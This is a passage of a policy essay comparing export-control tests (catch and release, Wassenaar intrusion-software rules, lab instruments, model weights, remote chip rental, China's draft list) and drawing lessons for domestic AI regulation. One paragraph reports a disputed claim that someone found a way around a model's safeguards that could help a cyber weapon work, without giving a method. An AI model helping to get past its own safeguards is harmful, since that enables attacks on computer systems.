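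BIS adopted a more detailed definition in a rule in the Federal Register (2013). For parts and software, it uses a method lawyers call "catch and release". It first catches any part for use in or with a listed item, then releases the part if it meets one of several conditions. The matching munitions rules, in the eCFR, the official online code, release screws, springs, wire and solder regardless of what they are used in. The law firm Steptoe describes another common release, for parts that are also used in uncontrolled products, with the same function and performance and much the same shape and fit.

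Whole products get no such releases. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* explains that under a single test, they are caught if the developer gave them properties responsible for the performance that the list describes, and released if not. Steptoe finds the wording of this test highly vague.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item or who the buyer is. A catch-all control extends this to unlisted items if the exporter knows of a prohibited use or the government tells it of one. As in other areas of American law, an exporter that ignores warning signs cannot plead ignorance. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately.

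Other controls apply to assistance instead of goods. European law, for example, requires authorisation for technical assistance with listed items if the provider knows they are meant for chemical weapons. The United States restricts what its citizens and residents may do to support such weapons or certain foreign military intelligence services, even if no American goods, software or technology cross a border. An American engineer who went to China to tune a system that recommends targets for military intelligence would therefore need a licence, even if Chinese programmers had written all the code.

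### One valve, from the factory to the buyer

Suppose a company in Ohio has developed a small steel hydraulic valve for a military transport aircraft, and a repair firm in Brazil wants to buy 200 of them. The company's export manager has to answer four questions:

1. Does a list name the valve itself? It is made of steel and measures 4 mm, so it fails the test for enrichment valves. Assume that no other entry names it.
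2. Is it specially designed for a listed item? The company developed it for a military aircraft, so the entry for military aircraft parts catches it.
3. Does a release apply? If the valve fits only the military aircraft, none does, and the company needs a licence for almost every country except Canada, unless an exception applies. If the same valve already flies in a crop-spraying plane, the release for civilian uses applies, and the company normally needs no licence for Brazil.
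4. Who is buying, and for what? The manager checks the firm against lists of restricted parties and looks for warning signs, such as a delivery address that belongs to a freight company. If the manager learns that the valves will go on to Chinese military aircraft, the company needs a licence even for the released valve.

If the company applies for a licence, BIS consults other departments and can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

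The manager needs engineering drawings, sales records and some facts about the customer, and nobody has to estimate how many deaths the valve makes possible. Export officials have replaced the question of what counts as "enabling" with narrower questions that a company can answer. This is a strong argument against the claim that such rules are too broad to administer.

The release for civilian uses also partly serves the same purpose as the specificity limit in the enabling view. Applied to software by analogy, it would exempt a supply scheduler that hospitals use as well as armies, but not a program written only to time deliveries to guns in action. However, civilian use is much easier to arrange for software than for a valve. A company could sell one copy of its program to a warehouse and claim the release. A general-purpose model has millions of civilian users from the start, so a test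 based on special design would almost never apply to it.

### Intrusion software

After the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western commercial software to spy on their citizens. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* names FinFisher and Hacking Team as examples of suppliers that other governments wanted to restrain. Those governments turned to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods and apply them through their own laws. In 2013, its 41 members added entries on "intrusion software".

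The members defined intrusion software as software specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and either to extract or alter data or to change how a program runs so that it executes instructions from outside. They controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The apparent reason, according to *Wassenaar public comment*, a submission by security researchers, was that a control on malware itself would stop researchers from sharing samples and discovering new weaknesses.

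The researchers agreed with that aim but thought the text failed to achieve it. The inner definition described techniques that ordinary programs also use, so every tool built around them became suspect. Just Security noted how hard it would be to write national rules that covered FinFisher but not automatic updaters. An updater also follows outside instructions to change how a program runs, and it may have to get past security software to do so.

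BIS proposed American rules in May 2015 and received many objections. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update* describes one scenario from the comments, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's software must wait for a licence before reporting it, and a criminal may find the same flaw in the meantime.

*Why changes to Wassenaar make* (2015), a blog post by a security researcher, argued that if sharing a discovery across a border is legally risky and giving it to one's own government is safe, more discoveries will end up with governments. Governments may then keep them for their own spying, which is the opposite of what the control's supporters wanted. The post added that the possibility of prosecution is enough to cause this, even if officials never prosecute anyone.

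The United States paused its rules and went back to the other Wassenaar members, all of which had already adopted the controls, according to an opinion piece in The Hill by a member of the US negotiating group. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who advised the US delegation, called the original intent "noble" in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar 'cyberweapons' agreement under Trump*, but warned that defenders would be unable to share the information they need to analyse malware.

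In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, along with some software for authorised updates. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, researchers had sought these exemptions for years. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, added that the new text would no longer hinder efforts to dismantle botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The United States adopted its version in 2021, with a licence exception that depends heavily on the customer's country and whether the customer is a government.

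The members first defined the software by what it does, then fixed the definition by exempting particular uses and, in the American version, particular users. No description of the software could have separated defenders from spies, because both may need the same technical knowledge.

It is unclear how much research the original text prevented, because most of the objections were predictions. In 2015, for example, Hewlett-Packard did withdraw from a hacking contest in Tokyo that rewarded people for finding flaws in phones, and the organiser said the company's lawyers were worried about the Wassenaar rules. There is equally little evidence that the controls reduced spying. Italy used its new power to revoke Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But Pegasus, the best-known spyware of the following years, came from Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member and whose government approved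 the export.

### Laboratory machines and the data they produce

Biological controls mostly cover physical equipment, which is easier to define. The Australia Group, an informal group of more than 40 governments, agrees on common export controls for materials and machines that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Its list includes fermenters of 20 litres or more that can grow dangerous organisms without releasing them into the air. Vaccine makers need these fermenters too, so an official checks the buyer before a sale. The list also covers automated machines that can make long stretches of DNA with few errors.

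Since 2021 the United States has also controlled software designed for the listed DNA machines if it can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. This control does not cover all software that could help to make a pathogen. For example, it does not cover a published genome model such as Evo 2, because its developers did not design it for these machines. American export rules also generally exempt published software.

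In January 2025 BIS also began requiring licences to export certain advanced flow cytometers, which measure many properties of individual cells, and certain mass spectrometers for studying whole proteins. It was concerned partly because these instruments produce large amounts of detailed biological data, which could be used to train AI models that help to design something harmful. BIS issued a separate rule on AI chips and model weights the same week, so the withdrawal of that rule did not by itself end the controls on these instruments.

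The control on the instrument is easy to apply because an official can check the specifications. But the instrument's link to harm is weak, because someone must run it on useful samples and train a model on the data before any of the usual steps from design to release can begin. A laboratory may also use public data or buy another country's instrument. Applying the control correctly therefore doesn't show that it prevents harm, so the government should have to show that the data are both important and hard to replace.

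### Model weights and the order against two Anthropic models

BIS also tried to control AI models in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes new licence requirements for advanced chips and a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt, so a developer could have avoided the control on its model by publishing the weights.

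Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that a cloud provider could be aiding a violation if a customer trained a model on its servers and exported the weights without a licence. It advised providers to ask customers about their plans.

The control never took practical effect. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025), but that month BIS said it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026. The episode therefore provides no evidence about whether a compute threshold would have worked for exports.

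In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two specific AI models. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to deny all foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch off both models for everyone. Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

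The order was an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had regularly used such letters for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never nearly this broadly. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, yet applied to foreigners from every country. The letter did not identify any military intelligence use that the models had enabled.

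The two sides disagreed about the danger. The former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find without a bypass. If Anthropic was right, a foreign attacker could have switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with almost no loss of capability.

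*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees. Some outputs might count as controlled information if they helped someone develop a cyber weapon. Controls on access are the hardest to justify because a user in Paris who receives an answer has not received the model.

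Commerce could argue that access gives away the model indirectly, since rivals can train their own models on enough of its answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing. With a lot of work, people can also reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States explicitly excludes that runnable version. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

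The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But the episode changed how companies release models. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) describes a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration has not published, so it is still unclear which models it covers. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's readiness to use export controls made an officially voluntary framework mandatory in practice.

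### Renting chips, and China's list

Chinese companies that cannot import advanced American chips have been able to rent them in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains guidance of 31 May from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under which a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for the chips even if it operates outside China. But the guidance did not cover a Malaysian data centre that owned the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers.

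Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026). The rule applies anywhere in the world and covers later changes of use. Data centres that already provide significant computing to such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

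"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is roughly 758 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed on the 16-bit numbers common in training, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

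The rule therefore covers customers who are far from training a leading model, such as a Chinese drug company that rents 1,000 chips to study proteins. A low limit makes some sense because a customer could spread its work over many sites. BIS counts data centres that share work as one, but 20 separate centres could still provide about 15,000 chips without any exceeding the limit.

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop remote computing from undermining existing limits on chip shipments. It also added licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described this as significantly more scrutiny of sales to data centres abroad.

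User-based rules still need technical checks. Under conditions BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026, some buyers must screen remote customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment to confirm what the chips can do. The applicant must also list its remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. Most of these duties resemble those that banks already have.

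On 16 October 2026, China published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. The government called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

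AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing a restricted model abroad but not using one through a programming interface. A foreign company could send questions to a model in Shanghai but might need permission to run the same model in Jakarta. China's draft thus restricts transferring the technology but not using it remotely, and American law does the same, according to the Harvard essay.

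The controls rest on quite different tests:

| Control | What triggers it | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment valves, fermenters and DNA machines | Size, material, output or accuracy | Capability |
| Intrusion-software tools, 2013 | Design for generating, operating or delivering such software | Function |
| Intrusion-software tools after 2017 | The same, with exemptions for disclosure and incident response | Function and use |
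| Laboratory instruments, January 2025 | Technical specifications | Capability |
| Model weights, January 2025 | Training computation, if the weights are unpublished | Capability, by proxy |
| Order against Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | The user's nationality | User, because of the models' capability |
| Remote computing, November 2026 | The customer's headquarters and the amount of computing | User |
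| China's draft, October 2026 | For prohibited AI models and agents, sensitive training data or the institutions served | Data source and use |

Capability tests work well for machines that do a few measurable things. As the technology becomes more general, governments rely more on who is using it, because a rule based only on the chip or model would also cover nearly every honest customer. But the location of a company's headquarters is an imperfect guide to its conduct. The November rule covers the Chinese drug company, but the rule's headquarters test would not cover a criminal group that rents the same chips through a company in a friendly country.

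### Delay, smuggling and substitution

Chip controls can delay a developer that has no good substitute for the chips. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains its models on 10,000 chips rented in Malaysia, and a new rule cuts that number to 5,000. A training run that took three months would then take about six. The delay would be shorter if the laboratory could buy enough Chinese chips or find a more efficient training method.

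Smuggling weakens the controls, but nobody can measure well by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The lower figure would be a minor problem, but several hundred thousand chips could supply several large data centres. The new licence requirements for five more countries suggest that BIS considers the problem serious.

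Substitution is easier to observe. Chinese companies rented chips abroad instead of importing them, and BIS had to write a new rule. If that rule works, they may buy more Chinese chips and become less exposed to later American controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of leading AI at all and that the United States could do more by regulating AI at home. Their conclusion is too strong if it means that delay has no value, since a year's delay may be enough to prepare a defence.

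Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption to keep foreigners' messages readable, so companies shipped weaker versions abroad. Many programs still accepted the weak keys long after the limits had eased. In 2015 researchers showed that this had made Americans less safe, because attackers could force browsers and websites, including American ones, to use the weak keys.

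Published model weights are even harder to control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints. Large quantities of chips are one candidate, since a company needs buildings and electricity to use them. Chip controls do little about a small biology model that runs on one computer.

The June order also burdened people who posed no threat. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an open letter complaining that the government had taken the best models away from people who defend computer networks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company that had built a controlled model into its own tools might have to check which employees could reach it. Foreign customers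 also learned that Washington could cut them off in an evening, which Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) interpreted as a message not to build their future on American AI.

These harms are real, but the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and nobody has published an estimate of the research or business lost. The government hasn't shown that the order prevented an attack, either. If other models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, the order's benefit was probably small.

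### Using this experience at home

A domestic regulator could adapt catch and release. It might list programs that take in intelligence data and produce the identities or locations of people and objects to attack. It could then release ordinary tools, such as a map display, that perform the same function equally well in civilian products. Suppliers of unlisted software would also have a duty if they knew that a customer was using it to choose targets. These rules would cover Maven's functions for suggesting targets, but would cover a spreadsheet only if its supplier knew about such use.

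Rules for general-purpose models would have to drop the exemption for civilian use, because every such model would qualify for it. A regulator would need a capability test instead, and there is little in the history of export controls to base one on. The only such test for model weights never took practical effect, and the June order had no published standard.

The intrusion-software case suggests a simple test for a draft definition. Before adopting it, a regulator could ask two officials to apply it separately to descriptions of 50 real programs, including some that are hard to classify, such as a convoy planner that hospitals also use. If the officials disagreed about 15 of the 50, the wording would need more work. If they agreed but the definition covered ten harmless programs, the regulator could add exemptions in a few weeks instead of waiting four years.

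Emergency powers over domestic use need stronger safeguards than those in export control. American export law exempts most of BIS's decisions from the ordinary rules on public consultation and judicial review, partly because it treats them as matters of foreign policy. That reasoning is much weaker when a government stops its own citizens from using a product. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a standard process for evaluating models and for proportionate remedies. In Fable's case, the government could have required Anthropic to block one kind of request and left the model otherwise available. A domestic law could also make an emergency order expire after, say, two weeks unless the government gave reasons to a court.

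Tests based on nationality or headquarters have little use in domestic regulation. Someone who misuses a biology model may be a citizen with a respectable employer, and an army's analysts will normally be citizens too. A domestic rule has to depend on a user's role, training and purpose. The duty to notice warning signs carries over, because a supplier can ask an American customer why it wants an unusual feature as easily as it can ask a Brazilian one.

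An export control can succeed by keeping a rival a year behind, but a rule meant to prevent harm should be judged by whether it makes people safer. Delaying an error-prone targeting system by a year does little for the people it would endanger, unless the army uses the time to test it. In biology, delay is more useful if governments use the time to strengthen other defences, such as screening DNA orders.

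The largest difference is that export control covers only transfers across borders, not a state's use of its own technology. The US government could require a licence before Palantir sold a targeting program to a foreign army, and could ask how that army protects civilians. Central Command needed no export licence to use Maven against Iran. A foreign army could therefore face more questions about civilian harm than Central Command over the same software.

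An army could set up its own licensing office, but the office would answer to the commanders whose software it reviewed. A legislature could instead withhold money for a targeting system until an inspector general had reported on its test results. The inspector would need access to classified records and enough technical staff to understand them. The inspector would also need the power to hold up delivery until their questions are answered, as export officials can already do with private companies.
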